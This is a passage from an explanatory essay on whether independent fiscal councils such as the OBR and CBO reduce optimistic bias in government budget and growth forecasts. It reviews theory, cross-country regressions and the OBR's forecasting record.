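| Strong scrutiny | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Strong scrutiny, few voters listen | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Strong scrutiny, optimistic council | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.425 |
| Strong scrutiny, pessimistic council | 0.8 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.175 |

When few voters listen to the council, official forecasts are as biased under strong scrutiny as under weak scrutiny. An optimistic council undoes most of the reduction in bias, and a pessimistic one leads the government to under-predict growth.

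### What voters can learn from a council

In the small model, exposure hurts by assumption. On VoxEU, the economists Roel Beetsma and Xavier Debrun explain why it might, treating a fiscal council as a source of clearer information for voters. In their theory, voters want competent politicians but can't observe competence directly, and politicians exploit this by borrowing too much.

Beetsma, Debrun and Sloof (2017), in *The Political Economy of Fiscal Transparency and Independent Fiscal Councils*, work this out for two parties and one election. Competence means how much a government can provide from given resources. Before the election, voters see the level of public services $g$, which depends on the government's competence, on its borrowing $d$ and on luck. They can't see $d$, because public accounts are hard to read, so good services might be the work of a capable government or of a heavily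 indebted one. Voters also pick up a vague signal $s$ about competence from budget documents, the press and politicians' statements. Their estimate of competence is a weighted average:

$$\hat{\eta} = \frac{h_0\,\bar{\eta} + h_g\,(g - \hat{d}\,) + h_s\,s}{h_0 + h_g + h_s}$$

Here $\bar{\eta}$ is the competence of an average politician and $\hat{d}$ is the borrowing voters expect. The weights $h$ measure how precise each piece of information is. One extra unit of hidden borrowing raises $g$ by one unit, and so raises the government's apparent competence by $h_g/(h_0+h_g+h_s)$.

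If all three weights equal 1, borrowing to impress voters raises the government's apparent competence by a third of a unit. If a fiscal council's reports raise $h_s$ to 4, the gain halves to a sixth. Voters already expect some hidden borrowing and allow for it, so on average it doesn't mislead them. But a government that stopped borrowing this way would look less competent than it was, because voters would still assume it was borrowing.

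Beetsma and Debrun expect that, with a council, voters would elect competent governments more often, and even incompetent governments would borrow less in order to look competent. The council would need no power over taxes or spending to have these effects. The theory concerns borrowing rather than forecasts, but an overly optimistic forecast is one way a government can make its finances hard to judge.

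### The signal enhancement capacity index

Beetsma and Debrun used the theory to rate existing councils. Their signal enhancement capacity index measures how well a council's design equips it to inform the public, and it has four parts:

- a broad mandate that covers the main things voters can't see, such as whether budget forecasts are accurate
- the ability to communicate with the public, for example through free reports
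- direct contact with the people who make the budget, for example through a duty on the government to explain why its forecasts differ from the council's
- independence from politics

One version of the index gives the four parts equal weight. The other counts the remaining three parts only if the council is independent, on the reasoning that voters learn little from a council that ministers control. If each part were scored from 0 to 1, a council with 0 for independence and 1 for everything else would get 0.75 on the first version and 0 on the second.

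On VoxEU, Beetsma and Debrun reported that almost two thirds of fiscal councils appeared relatively well designed, but they compared each council with the international average on independence and the other features, and counted those up to half a standard deviation below average as borderline passes. Because this standard is relative, many councils would pass even if all of them were weak. The index also covers only design, so it doesn't measure whether a council uses its powers or whether anyone reads its reports.

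### When information is not enough

How an independent council could reduce excessive government borrowing depends on the cause, and Calmfors and Wren-Lewis examined several possibilities. If voters don't know the true state of public finances, the council can tell them. If spending ministers each fight for a share of the budget and ignore the total, the council's figures can help the finance minister resist them. But if today's voters knowingly leave debt to their children, a better forecast would change nothing. In that situation, Calmfors and Wren-Lewis saw a strong case for letting an independent body decide the size of the deficit, which no country had done when they wrote in 2011.

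They divided a council's possible work into core and optional tasks. The core tasks are to check whether the government met its past targets and is likely to meet its future ones, to analyse whether its debts are sustainable, and to judge how transparent its accounts are. Costing policies, forecasting the economy and recommending policy are optional. They thought the decision to give a council forecasting work should depend partly on whether the country already had another independent forecaster. Policy recommendations give the public a clear standard for judging the government, but can also make the council's analysis look political.

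### Decorative councils

One objection to fiscal councils is that the governments most inclined to mislead have the least reason to create an effective council. In the model above, the government's expected payoff at the bias it chooses is $a^2/(2pc)$, which falls from 0.025 to about 0.006 when the chance of exposure, $p$, rises from 0.2 to 0.8. A government that could set $p$ itself would therefore keep it low. Under pressure, such governments might create councils just for show, which Beetsma and Debrun call "smokescreens".

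Many councils are small. The European Commission put the median staff of an EU fiscal council at 6.5, including four economists and legal experts. One of Luxembourg's two councils had a budget of 100,000 euros in 2024, and a quarter of the EU's councils received no invitations to parliamentary hearings that year. None of this proves bad intent, since Luxembourg leaves its economic forecast to a separate statistics institute, and more than half of the EU's councils receive staff, premises or other help from elsewhere.

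Beetsma and colleagues found that even a self-interested government may want an effective council. If voters judge parties only on competence, hidden borrowing is costly and wins no votes on average. The government would like to stop, and a council lets it do so without looking incompetent. In the small model, by contrast, the government always benefits from optimism. But voters also like parties for reasons such as ideology, so some governments start with a lead. A popular government may then prefer to have no effective council, because clearer information could reveal that it is less competent than voters assume. A moderately unpopular government still gains from one, because the same information might improve voters' opinion of it.

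The theory also implies that a very popular government may borrow more if a council reduces its chance of re-election, because its opponents are then more likely to have to repay the debt. Beetsma and colleagues therefore recommend combining councils with fiscal rules. They also report that governments tend to be in a stronger position in countries without councils. This fits the theory but does not show that strong governments blocked councils.

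A government may also create a council to constrain its successor. Ministers who expect to lose the next election might accept an honest forecaster for a year or two so that their opponents will have to face one too. Calmfors and Wren-Lewis point out that a government finds it hard to ignore a body it set up itself, but the successor didn't set up this one and can dismiss it as the other party's creation.

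A government may also want an independent council because it could lower the interest rate on its debt. Suppose the invented country, with a GDP of 2,000 billion, owes 60% of GDP, and lenders accept a rate a quarter of a percentage point lower because they trust its council. The government saves 3 billion a year once it has refinanced the whole debt. If lenders can recognise a council that is independent in name only, they won't lower the rate for it, so the government has a reason to create one that is actually independent. However, lenders tend to worry least about public finances in booms, which is when Frankel found official forecasts most optimistic.

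Outside requirements can make a government create a council it doesn't want. Ireland promised one in its December 2010 aid agreement with the EU and the International Monetary Fund. About a dozen EU countries had a council in 2011, and the European Commission expected all 27 to have one by January 2026. Outsiders can check that a council exists more easily than they can make it effective. When the Network of EU IFIs, the councils' association, asked members about progress in writing the 2024 directive into national law, 11 were satisfied, 12 called it insufficient and two saw none. *Improving Fiscal Performance Through Fiscal Councils*, an OECD working paper, concluded that good institutions don't produce lasting discipline without sustained political commitment.

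Legislatures can also create watchdogs themselves, so the objection's assumption that the government decides whether to have one does not always hold. South Korea's legislature and the US Congress both did so because they wanted more control over public money. Legislators have good reason to want an honest forecast when another party runs the executive, but less when their own party does.

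## Evidence from comparisons of countries and states

If independent forecasting institutions restrain governments, official forecasts should be less optimistic in countries that have them. Economists have tested this by comparing countries with and without such an institution, and by comparing forecasts from the same country before and after it created one. Most of the results show less optimism when a country has such an institution. But the estimates are imprecise, and countries that create these institutions may differ from other countries in ways that also affect their forecasts.

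### How much optimism there is to remove

*Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) expands the data from Frankel's earlier study but keeps only the 24 countries with at least ten years of budget forecasts. Most of the excluded countries were in Central and Eastern Europe. Their forecasts fell almost entirely in the years around the financial crisis and could have distorted the averages.

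| Years ahead | Over-prediction of the budget balance, 24 countries (% of GDP) | Same, 17 European countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 2.4 |

Every country counts equally in these averages, however many forecasts it made. Greece, Ireland and Portugal made the most optimistic forecasts in Europe one and two years ahead.

Governments in deficit kept forecasting that the deficit would soon shrink, as if deficits went away by themselves. For each extra 1% of GDP in the deficit, European governments forecast that the budget balance would improve by an extra 0.47% of GDP over the following year. It actually improved by an extra 0.17%. The current budget balance and the state of the economy together explained two thirds of the variation in the improvements that governments forecast three years ahead, but only about 5% of the variation in the actual improvements.

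The optimism was greatest among euro countries whose deficits already exceeded the 3% limit. Their forecasts were more optimistic than those of countries outside the euro with equally excessive deficits, by about 1.8% of GDP one year ahead (standard error 0.66) and about 2.2% two years ahead (standard error 1.02). The limit formally applied to all EU members, but only euro members faced the threat of sanctions.

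Euro governments probably made optimistic forecasts to get around the 3% deficit limit, but the data cannot quite isolate the limit as the cause. When Frankel and Schreger accounted for both the size of a euro country's deficit and whether it breached the limit, the breach was no longer statistically significant. Euro governments with large deficits may have been more optimistic regardless of where the limit was set. Like Frankel and Schreger, Gilbert and de Jong later found over-optimism in euro countries at risk of exceeding 3%, but not in comparable countries outside the euro.

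*Is the Road to Hell Paved with Good Intentions?* (Beetsma, Busse and colleagues, 2022) examined a larger and later dataset, the budget plans that 27 EU countries sent to Brussels between 1998 and 2020. Unlike in the earlier dataset, the average one-year-ahead error was close to zero. On average, Greece over-predicted its budget balance by 2% of GDP and Luxembourg under-predicted its own by about 1.75%, but few other national averages differed significantly from zero. Forecasts across the EU were slightly optimistic up to 2008 and slightly pessimistic afterwards.

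Differences in the data help reconcile the two sets of figures. Frankel and Schreger's data end in 2011, soon after a severe recession, while the later study adds about ten more countries and eight more years, which were mostly a recovery. It also averages only the errors in one-year-ahead forecasts, where the bias was always smallest. Even so, the near-zero average changes what a remedy has to do, because a council that made every EU government half a point more cautious would improve Greece's forecasts but make Luxembourg's worse.

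### Private forecasters as a yardstick

An average error depends heavily on what happened in the years studied. Frankel and Schreger (2016), in *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, got around this by comparing governments with private forecasters. They used the monthly surveys of the firm Consensus Economics and matched each official forecast with a private average from within two months of it. With $F^{gov}$ for the official forecast, $F^{priv}$ for the private one and $A$ for the outturn,

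$$(F^{gov} - A) - (F^{priv} - A) = F^{gov} - F^{priv}$$

The outturn cancels, so a recession that surprised everybody cannot create a difference between the two.

| Forecast | Countries | Official over-prediction | Private over-prediction | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 1 year ahead (points) | 26 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.16 (0.03) |
| Growth, 2 years ahead (points) | 23 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 0.14 (0.05) |
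| Budget balance, 1 year ahead (% of GDP) | 12 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.26 (0.08) |
| Budget balance, 2 years ahead (% of GDP) | 10 | 1.06 | 0.58 | 0.48 (0.09) |

Governments were more optimistic than forecasters with no budget to defend. All four differences are statistically significant, although most of the individual errors are not significantly different from zero.

Private forecasters also over-predicted growth two years ahead, by about nine tenths as much as the governments did. An independent body whose forecasts matched the private average would therefore have removed only about a tenth of the governments' error. It could have removed more of the two-year error in budget balance forecasts, because private forecasters shared only about half of it. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) suggests a reason for the difference. Many organisations forecast growth,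 so a government forecast far from the rest looks odd. Few outsiders forecast the public finances, and a finance ministry knows far more about them than anyone else.

A gap between official and private forecasts also helped predict over-optimism in the official ones. Frankel and Schreger found that when a government's one-year growth forecast was one percentage point higher than the private forecast, it was about 0.7 points more over-optimistic. For budget forecasts two years ahead, a gap of 1% of GDP went with additional over-prediction of about 1.2% of GDP, though this was significant only at the 10% level. The link for one-year budget forecasts was not statistically significant. Private forecasts were more useful for identifying habitually optimistic governments than unusually optimistic years. The Greek government forecast faster growth than private forecasters did in 11 years out of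 12.

Some of the gap could come from timing, because governments finish their forecasts some weeks before publishing them and private forecasters may have seen newer data. That would make official forecasts look optimistic when the economy was getting worse and pessimistic when it was improving, so timing probably doesn't explain a gap that lasts for years.

Independence from the finance minister doesn't guarantee a better forecast. Merola and Pérez compared European governments' budget forecasts with those of the European Commission, which no national minister controls. As Frankel and Schreger report, the Commission's forecasts were no better and suffered from similar political distortions. Merola and Pérez partly attributed this to a lack of inside information, and favoured having national bodies make the forecasts. Frankel and Schreger add that governments can pressure international organisations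 before they publish their forecasts. The Commission's record suggests that a national council without a right to the finance ministry's data would do little better.

### Countries with an independent forecaster

In their 2013 paper, Frankel and Schreger also tested whether governments made less biased budget forecasts when an independent institution published its own. Their data covered 15 EU countries, with 218 forecasts one year ahead and 196 two years ahead. No EU country was legally required to use the independent budget forecast, so the test covers the effect of a rival forecast on the government's own, but not the effect of delegating the forecast to an independent institution.

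They reported that independent forecasts reduced the bias in euro countries by more than 2% of GDP. This overstates the result, because that figure measures how much more the independent forecasts helped inside the euro than outside it. Outside the euro, countries with an independent forecast were about 1% of GDP *more* optimistic. The effect for a euro country is the sum of the two estimates:

$$0.96 - 2.27 = -1.31 \text{ (one year ahead)} \qquad 1.01 - 2.48 = -1.47 \text{ (two years ahead)}$$

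These figures apply to a country with a balanced budget and output at its trend. For euro countries already over the 3% limit, the same calculation gives larger reductions of 2.7% of GDP at one year and 2.8% at two years.

An improvement of 1.3% of GDP would still be more than twice the average one-year bias in the 17 European countries. The results for countries outside the euro give some reason for doubt. Among those over the 3% limit, official forecasts two years ahead were more optimistic by about 4.5% of GDP where there was an independent forecast, and Frankel and Schreger said the main part of that effect was unclear to them. Only Denmark, Sweden and the United Kingdom stayed outside the euro throughout, so a few unusual budgets could have produced this result. If so, those budgets also affect the estimate of how much more independent forecasts helped inside the euro.

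Comparing one country with another has a basic weakness. Finland may have made careful forecasts long before it had a council, and Greece careless ones. Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues tried to deal with this in 2018 by following each of 27 EU countries over time. Their equation, slightly simplified, was

$$e_{it} = \mu_i + \delta_t + \beta\, C_{i,t-1} + \gamma X_{i,t-1} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $e_{it}$ is country $i$'s forecast error for year $t$, and $C$ equals 1 if the country had a council the year before. $X$ stands for other influences, such as public debt and the strength of fiscal rules. The country fixed effect $\mu_i$ accounts for permanent differences between countries, and $\delta_t$ for whatever affected all countries in the same year. $\beta$ therefore measures the change in a country's forecast errors after it created a council, compared with the change elsewhere.

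Invented figures for two countries show the logic:

| Average over-prediction (% of GDP) | Before 2011 | After 2011 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country that created a council in 2011 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Country that did not | 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.7 |

The country with the council improved by 1 point, and the country without one improved by 0.7 points. The method's estimate of the council's effect is the difference, 0.3 points.

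The method gives uncertain results for both budget and growth forecasts when applied to real data. In the raw averages, over-prediction of the primary balance (the budget balance before interest payments) was about 0.7% of GDP lower in countries and years with a council. The regression estimate was about the same, but its standard error was 0.53, which gives a rough 95% range from 1.8% of GDP less optimism to 0.3% more. For growth, the raw difference was just over 0.1 points. The regression estimate was larger, at 0.34 points less optimism, but it was not significant either. Measuring the council's presence two years earlier made the budget result significant at the 10% level.

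Beetsma and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that councils "seem to eliminate optimistic biases" in budget forecasts. In their abstract, they wrote only that forecasts are "possibly less optimistic", which is closer to the results.

The evidence on accuracy was somewhat stronger. With a council, the absolute error in the primary balance forecast was smaller by about 1.1% of GDP (standard error 0.60), roughly two thirds of the average error. The result was significant at the 10% level or better in most versions of the regression. Councils are unlikely to have caused all of this improvement, because most budget errors of that size come from events nobody foresaw, and many of the councils only commented on the finance ministry's forecasts. Growth forecasts did not become more accurate, so they cannot explain the improvement.

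Beetsma, Busse and colleagues (2022) used a longer run of data but left out country fixed effects. Councils seldom appear, disappear or change their duties, so fixed effects leave little variation to study. The researchers estimated that budget outturns, relative to forecasts, were better by 0.59% of GDP in countries with a council than in countries without one. The result is highly significant, but it comes largely from comparing countries with each other, and they warn that it may partly reflect lasting national differences.

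The table puts the main estimates on one scale. A negative number means less optimism.

| Study | Sample | Comparison | Effect (standard error) | Country fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankel and Schreger, 2013 | 15 EU countries, up to 2011 | Euro countries with and without an independent budget forecast, 1 year ahead | −1.31% of GDP (not reported for the sum) | No |
| Frankel and Schreger, 2016 | 12 countries, mostly up to 2013 | Private and official budget forecasts, 1 year ahead | −0.26% of GDP (0.08) | Not needed |
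| Beetsma and colleagues, 2018 | 27 EU countries, from 1999 | With and without a council, growth | −0.34 points (0.29) | Yes |
| Same | Same | With and without a council, primary balance | −0.74% of GDP (0.53) | Yes |
| Beetsma and colleagues, 2022 | 27 EU countries, 2000–2018 | With and without a council, budget balance | −0.59% of GDP (0.20) | No |
| Same | 27 EU countries, 2000–2016 | With and without a council that produces or assesses the economic forecast | −0.22% of GDP (0.18) | No |
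| Same | Same | With and without such a council that also has high media impact | −0.53% of GDP (0.19) | No |

All the estimates have the expected sign, but the studies draw on many of the same budgets, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among seven separate experiments would be. The only study whose results are compatible with an effect of zero is the one that does most to remove lasting differences between countries.

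A negative number also doesn't always mean a smaller bias. In the 2022 study the average error was already close to zero, so moving every forecast 0.59% of GDP towards caution would replace a small bias with a larger one in the opposite direction. The regression can't show whether councils corrected optimism or encouraged excessive caution. Part of the effect came from tax receipts. In countries with councils, revenue exceeded the forecast by an extra 0.4% of GDP, while spending showed no significant difference. A finance ministry could produce that result by forecasting taxes more honestly or by deliberately underestimating them.

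### Media attention and the council's job

In their 2022 results, Beetsma and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.22% of GDP for councils with a duty to produce or assess the economic forecast. This estimate is not statistically significant, and it is smaller than the estimate for having any council, even though councils with this duty should have the most influence over the forecast. The two estimates cover slightly different years, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, the pattern fits poorly with the idea that councils improve forecasts mainly by working on them. It fits better with the possibility that countries with councils just budget more carefully.

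Among the councils with a forecasting duty, those with high media impact did better, at 0.53% of GDP. This fits the theory that a council works by informing voters. But the authors did not test whether the high-impact councils differed from forecasting councils in general, and the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap. Journalists may also pay more attention to a council in a country where budget honesty is already a political issue, and politicians there would have reason to be careful regardless of the coverage.

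The same authors prefer councils that produce the forecast over councils that only endorse it. On VoxEU they describe refusing to endorse a forecast as a "nuclear option" that a council will use only as a last resort, which leaves the government some room to exaggerate. They also argue that producing forecasts gives a council skills it can use in its other work. They suggest it might be better still for the council to produce the budget forecast too.

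These arguments are sensible, but the data don't test them because the regression groups councils that produce forecasts with councils that assess them. Few EU councils produced the official forecast, so separating the two groups would have left very little to compare.

Beetsma and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in 2018. When they replaced the simple presence of a council with particular features, such as legal independence or a protected budget, they could not identify any that mattered more than the others. They also split the councils by age and by whether countries had created them on their own initiative or under outside pressure, but the groups were too small to give reliable results. The cross-country evidence therefore offers hardly any guidance on how to design a council, even though a well-protected institution with 50 staff is obviously different from a committee of three.

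### Why a council might get credit it hasn't earned

A government that values honest forecasts may both produce them and create a council, so honest forecasts and councils would be correlated even if councils had no effect. Frankel and Schreger acknowledged this problem in 2013, but their method does not rule it out. It removes shocks common to all countries in a given year but not lasting differences between countries. They also did not control for the strength of national fiscal rules when they tested independent forecasts, although they found in a separate test that euro countries with strong national rules made less optimistic forecasts. If a country adopted both, their comparison could therefore attribute the rule's effect to the council.

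Lasting national differences can matter a great deal to the results, as the 2022 paper shows. When Beetsma and colleagues included country fixed effects, higher public debt was associated with budgets that turned out better than forecast. When they removed those effects, the relationship reversed, and high-debt countries appeared over-optimistic. The data were the same, so the reversal came entirely from differences between countries. The paper's estimate for councils comes only from the version without country fixed effects.

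Fixed effects would remove the influence of a constant national habit of honesty, but not of a change in attitude. If a new government takes office after a scandal over false budget figures, tells its officials to be more careful and sets up a council in the same year, the regression will attribute the effects of both changes to the council. Economists usually deal with this by looking for an instrument, something that makes a country more likely to create a council but has no other connection with its forecasts. In 2018, Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues considered several candidates, including the share of old people in the population and membership of the euro, and found none suitable. They were partly reassured by the idea that the preferences behind good institutions change slowly, so country fixed effects should capture most of them.

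This reassurance is weaker for councils created in a crisis. Two thirds of the 39 councils in the worldwide dataset date from after 2007, and many European governments created theirs after large forecast errors. Greece's budget balance in 2009 was worse than forecast by 9.8% of GDP, and its parliamentary budget office started work in 2010. Ireland's balance in 2010 was worse than forecast by 20.8% of GDP, and its fiscal council started in 2011.

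Errors will almost certainly shrink after a year like that, with or without a council. A miss of 20.8% of GDP, averaged over ten forecasts, adds about two percentage points to a country's average error before its council was created. Year effects remove only the part of the crisis that all countries shared. Ireland's error was far above the European average, and the part that remains makes the new council look effective.

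Beetsma and colleagues partly checked for this by adding each country's ten-year borrowing rate, which rose most where the debt crisis was worst. With that control, the estimated reduction in budget optimism was 0.39% of GDP instead of 0.74%. The check also cut the sample from 27 countries to 19, so the smaller sample may explain part of the drop, but either way the estimate is fragile.

The data in Frankel and Schreger (2013) have less of this problem, because they end in 2011, before most of the new councils had much of a record. But the European Commission's database did not record how each institution's duties had changed, so Frankel and Schreger assumed that a body making independent budget forecasts in 2010 had done so since it was founded. If some started later, the comparison counts years without an independent forecast as years with one, which would probably make the estimated effect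 too small.

EU law might have provided a better test, because a council that a government was required to create is less likely to reflect that government's own change in attitude. But the requirement took effect in many countries at around the same time, so the effect of the councils is hard to separate from that of everything else that happened after the debt crisis.

The number of countries limits all of these studies. A panel of 27 countries over 15 years can contain more than 300 forecasts, but creating a council is a single decision that applies to every later forecast in that country. The number of independent experiments is therefore closer to the number of councils created during the period than to the number of forecasts. The standard errors in these studies allow for correlation between forecasts from the same country, which is one reason they are so large.

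Comparing official forecasts with private ones avoids several of these difficulties, since both are for the same country and year. These comparisons show that governments are more optimistic than disinterested forecasters who have less information. They can't show that a government would have listened to those forecasters, or that a publicly funded council would be equally disinterested.

### Tax forecasts and American states

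Tax receipts offer a narrower test than the budget balance because they don't depend on unexpected spending. Büttner and Kauder (2010), in *Revenue Forecasting Practices*, compared official tax forecasts in a small group of OECD countries. Average errors were small in most of them, but some countries' forecasts were much more precise than others'. Forecasts tended to be more accurate where forecasters were more independent of the government, even after accounting for differences in tax systems and economic uncertainty. This finding concerns accuracy rather than optimism, and with so few countries it has the same selection problem.

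States within one country are easier to compare than countries are. American states, for example, share a currency, a central bank and a national business cycle, so fewer outside influences can explain why one forecasts better than another. Boylan found that state governments' forecasts had an election-year bias, according to Frankel and Schreger's 2016 review of the research.

*Political Appointments, Civil Service Systems, and Bureaucratic Competence* (Krause, Lewis and Douglas 2006) compared the revenue forecasts of state executive agencies by whether their leaders and staff were appointed by politicians or hired on merit under civil service rules. The most accurate agencies mixed the two, with either a political appointee leading career staff or a career official leading staff who lacked civil service protection. This complicates the case for independence, because agencies whose leaders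 and staff were all hired on merit were more insulated from politics but forecast less accurately.

An agency that mixes appointed leaders with career staff may do better because the two groups have reasons to check each other. An appointee may ask a question that the career forecasters have stopped asking, and staff with secure jobs can resist an appointee who wants a convenient answer. People with the same background and the same kind of job may more easily agree on a mistake.

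The findings of Krause and colleagues count against the assumption that each further step away from politics will improve a forecast. They don't show that finance ministries should keep control of their forecasts. The study compared agencies inside the executive branch, so it provides little evidence about a council outside it, and it measured accuracy, not bias. The mix that Krause and colleagues favour also resembles some arrangements for independent bodies, in which politicians choose the head and the head chooses the staff on merit.

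### The £37 to 55 billion estimate

The Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that independent fiscal institutions such as the OBR help reduce government borrowing costs. In *The OBR*, Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026) put the implied saving for Britain at £37 billion to £55 billion a year.

They reached this range by taking estimates from studies of several countries, in which effective fiscal rules monitored by a council went with interest rates 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points lower. They then multiplied those rates by Britain's entire gross government debt. The figures imply debt of about £3.1 trillion:

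$$0.012 \times 3{,}100 \approx 37 \qquad\qquad 0.018 \times 3{,}100 \approx 56$$

The small difference at the top comes from rounding.

The calculation estimates borrowing costs without using data on forecast errors, so it is not evidence about forecast bias. Lenders might accept a lower rate because a country's rules keep its debt down, because its accounts are easier to understand, or because they expect the government to correct a deficit quickly. Any of these could happen while official forecasts remained as optimistic as before. A council could also remove the bias without changing the interest rate if lenders were already discounting the government's forecasts.

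The estimate also covers a fiscal rule and a council together, so it doesn't show how much of the saving came from the council. Cautious governments may both borrow cheaply and be more willing to create councils, the same selection problem that affects the studies of forecasts. The full saving would appear only after Britain had refinanced all its debt.

Curtice and colleagues treat better forecasting as a separate benefit and say the evidence for it is also strong. On optimism in particular, the comparisons between countries support the weaker claim that governments with councils have probably made somewhat more cautious budget forecasts. Nobody has measured the difference well, and the councils may have caused only part of it.

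## The forecasting records of the CBO and the OBR

The CBO and the OBR both have records long enough to judge without comparing countries. Whether their forecasts are less optimistic than the government's is a separate question from whether they are accurate. The OBR took over forecasting from the Treasury in 2010, so comparisons between the two have to use forecasts for different years. The CBO and the White House forecast the same years, which makes comparing them fairer.

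### The OBR and the Treasury before it

In August 2023, the OBR published *The OBR's forecast performance*, a working paper on the 27 forecasts it had made in its first 13 years. The paper compared them with forecasts by outside economists, the Bank of England, official forecasters elsewhere in Europe, and the Treasury over the previous 20 years. According to its *Forecast evaluation report* (2023), the OBR had tended to overestimate real growth and underestimate borrowing, as finance ministries do in Frankel's data.

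The size and even the direction of the growth error depend on how far ahead the OBR was looking. The financial news service MNI and a July 2025 news report on the site of WDEZ, an American radio station, give these averages from the OBR's update of its record since 2010:

| Years ahead | Average error in annual real growth (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 |
| 2 | +0.3 |
| 5 | +0.7 |

The OBR's forecasts have been too pessimistic about the coming year and too optimistic about later years. Its average error two years ahead is about a quarter of the 1.1 percentage points in Frankel's 33 countries, though many of his series end in a severe recession. The OBR found the same pattern among outside forecasters, who had no fiscal rule to meet.

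According to the OBR's working paper, the pandemic had made the OBR's average errors larger than the Treasury's at every horizon. But ministers told Parliament in 2024 that the same paper had found the OBR's growth and borrowing forecasts "typically" more accurate than the Treasury's (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the HM Treasury*). Both can be true if the OBR did better in most years and far worse in one or two.

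The pandemic errors were large enough to distort averages of the OBR's forecasting record. The OBR reported in an earlier edition of its *Forecast evaluation report* that it had underestimated borrowing by £258.0 billion for 2020-21 and then overestimated it by £108.6 billion for 2021-22. Across the two years, the mean absolute error is £183 billion. The mean error is an underestimate of £75 billion, which comes entirely from a pandemic that no budget forecast had included and so is not evidence of heavy optimism. Averaged over 13 years, the 2020-21 error alone adds about £20 billion to the mean absolute error.

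The OBR's working paper therefore also measures how volatile growth and borrowing were in each era, using the standard deviation of their year-to-year changes. One way to use that information is to divide the typical miss by the volatility:

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\text{mean absolute error}}{\text{standard deviation of yearly changes}}$$

As a hypothetical example, if the Treasury's growth forecasts missed by 1 point on average when the standard deviation of growth was 1.5 points, and the OBR's missed by 2 points when it was 4, dividing the average error by the standard deviation would give 0.67 for the Treasury and 0.5 for the OBR. The OBR would have larger errors but a better record for the conditions it faced. This adjustment is rough because a big change that everyone expects raises the standard deviation without making growth harder to forecast.

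Early verdicts relied on far less evidence. In *OBR: so far, we're less reliable than the Treasury*, the journalist Ed Conway pointed out that the OBR's year-ahead growth forecasts from June 2010 were off by 1.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.3 for the Treasury since 1990. This compares one round of forecasts with two decades of them, so a difference of 0.1 points is almost no evidence of either forecaster's accuracy.

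The tendency to under-predict borrowing began well before the OBR was created. *Chancellors' responses to economic news*, a paper from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, compares borrowing since 1982-83 with the official forecasts for each year. Borrowing exceeded the median forecast about three-quarters of the time, whereas with unbiased forecasts it would have done so close to half the time. This figure combines Treasury and OBR forecasts, so it can't show whether the tendency weakened after 2010, but the researchers still found it in the 2010s.

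### Where the £65 billion went

The British government borrowed £152 billion in 2024-25. The OBR had forecast £85 billion in March 2023 and £87 billion in March 2024, just before the financial year began. Both forecasts were too low by about 2% of GDP, although the OBR had another year of information when it made the second.

The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) splits such misses into three causes. Economic factors are changes in variables such as inflation, wages and interest rates. Policy changes are those the government announced after the forecast. "Fiscal forecasting differences" are the remainder, including the effects of faulty models and poor judgements. The table shows each cause's effect on borrowing in billions of pounds, calculated as its effect on spending minus its effect on receipts. Some totals differ slightly because of rounding.

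| Cause | Spending, March 2023 forecast | Receipts, March 2023 forecast | Borrowing, March 2023 forecast | Spending, March 2024 forecast | Receipts, March 2024 forecast | Borrowing, March 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic factors | +40 | +68 | −28 | +18 | +20 | −2 |
| Later policy changes | +32 | −22 | +53 | +26 | +1 | +25 |
| Forecasting differences | +29 | −10 | +39 | +19 | −20 | +40 |
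| Reclassification | +1 | −1 | +2 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Total | +101 | +35 | +66 | +64 | 0 | +65 |

The OBR attributes the misses largely to the energy price shock that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine and to the government's response. Judging by the OBR's own figures, however, the direct effect of the shock appears to have been lower borrowing, because unexpected inflation raised tax receipts by more than it raised spending on debt interest and benefits. Economic factors alone would have left borrowing £28 billion below the March 2023 forecast and £2 billion below the March 2024 one.

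The shock still did much of its damage through policy. Inflation eroded the value of departmental budgets, and governments then topped them up, to £33 billion above the March 2023 plans in 2024-25. Two cuts to employees' National Insurance contributions, a payroll tax, cost another £19 billion. The OBR has to base its forecast on stated government policy, so it could not have included these changes in March 2023 even if its staff had expected them.

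Neither the economy nor later policy explains the remaining error of about £40 billion in each forecast. Part of it arose because the OBR assumed that departments would leave more of their capital budgets unspent than they did, a mistake it had also made for the previous year. Onshore corporation tax came in £9 billion below the March 2024 forecast for reasons unrelated to profits or policy, mostly among small companies, and income tax from the self-employed was also lower than forecast. The OBR also found that it had consistently been too pessimistic about revenue from the tax on insurance premiums.

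The earlier arithmetic, in which half a point of missing growth produced a deficit, does not explain the OBR's errors in this episode. In March 2024, the OBR underestimated real growth by 0.3 points and still underestimated borrowing by £65 billion. In March 2023, it overestimated growth but underestimated receipts, because taxes depend on the cash size of the economy and prices rose much faster than it expected. It had forecast inflation of 0.6% for 2024-25, and the outturn was 2.4%.

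A forecast can also be right by accident. In July 2020, the OBR's central pandemic scenario put borrowing in 2024-25 at £116 billion, closer to the outturn than either later forecast. But it underestimated spending by £216 billion and receipts by £180 billion, and the two errors mostly cancelled. The March 2023 forecast was too optimistic about borrowing but too pessimistic about the debt ratio. It put debt at 102.4% of GDP, but the outturn was 93.2%, mainly because statisticians later revised the size of the economy upwards.

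### Outside forecasters made similar mistakes

The OBR set its forecasts for 2024 beside the median of outside forecasts from about the same dates:

| | Outturn | OBR, 1 year ahead | Outside, 1 year ahead | OBR, 2 years ahead | Outside, 2 years ahead | OBR, 5 years ahead | Outside, 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real growth (%) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
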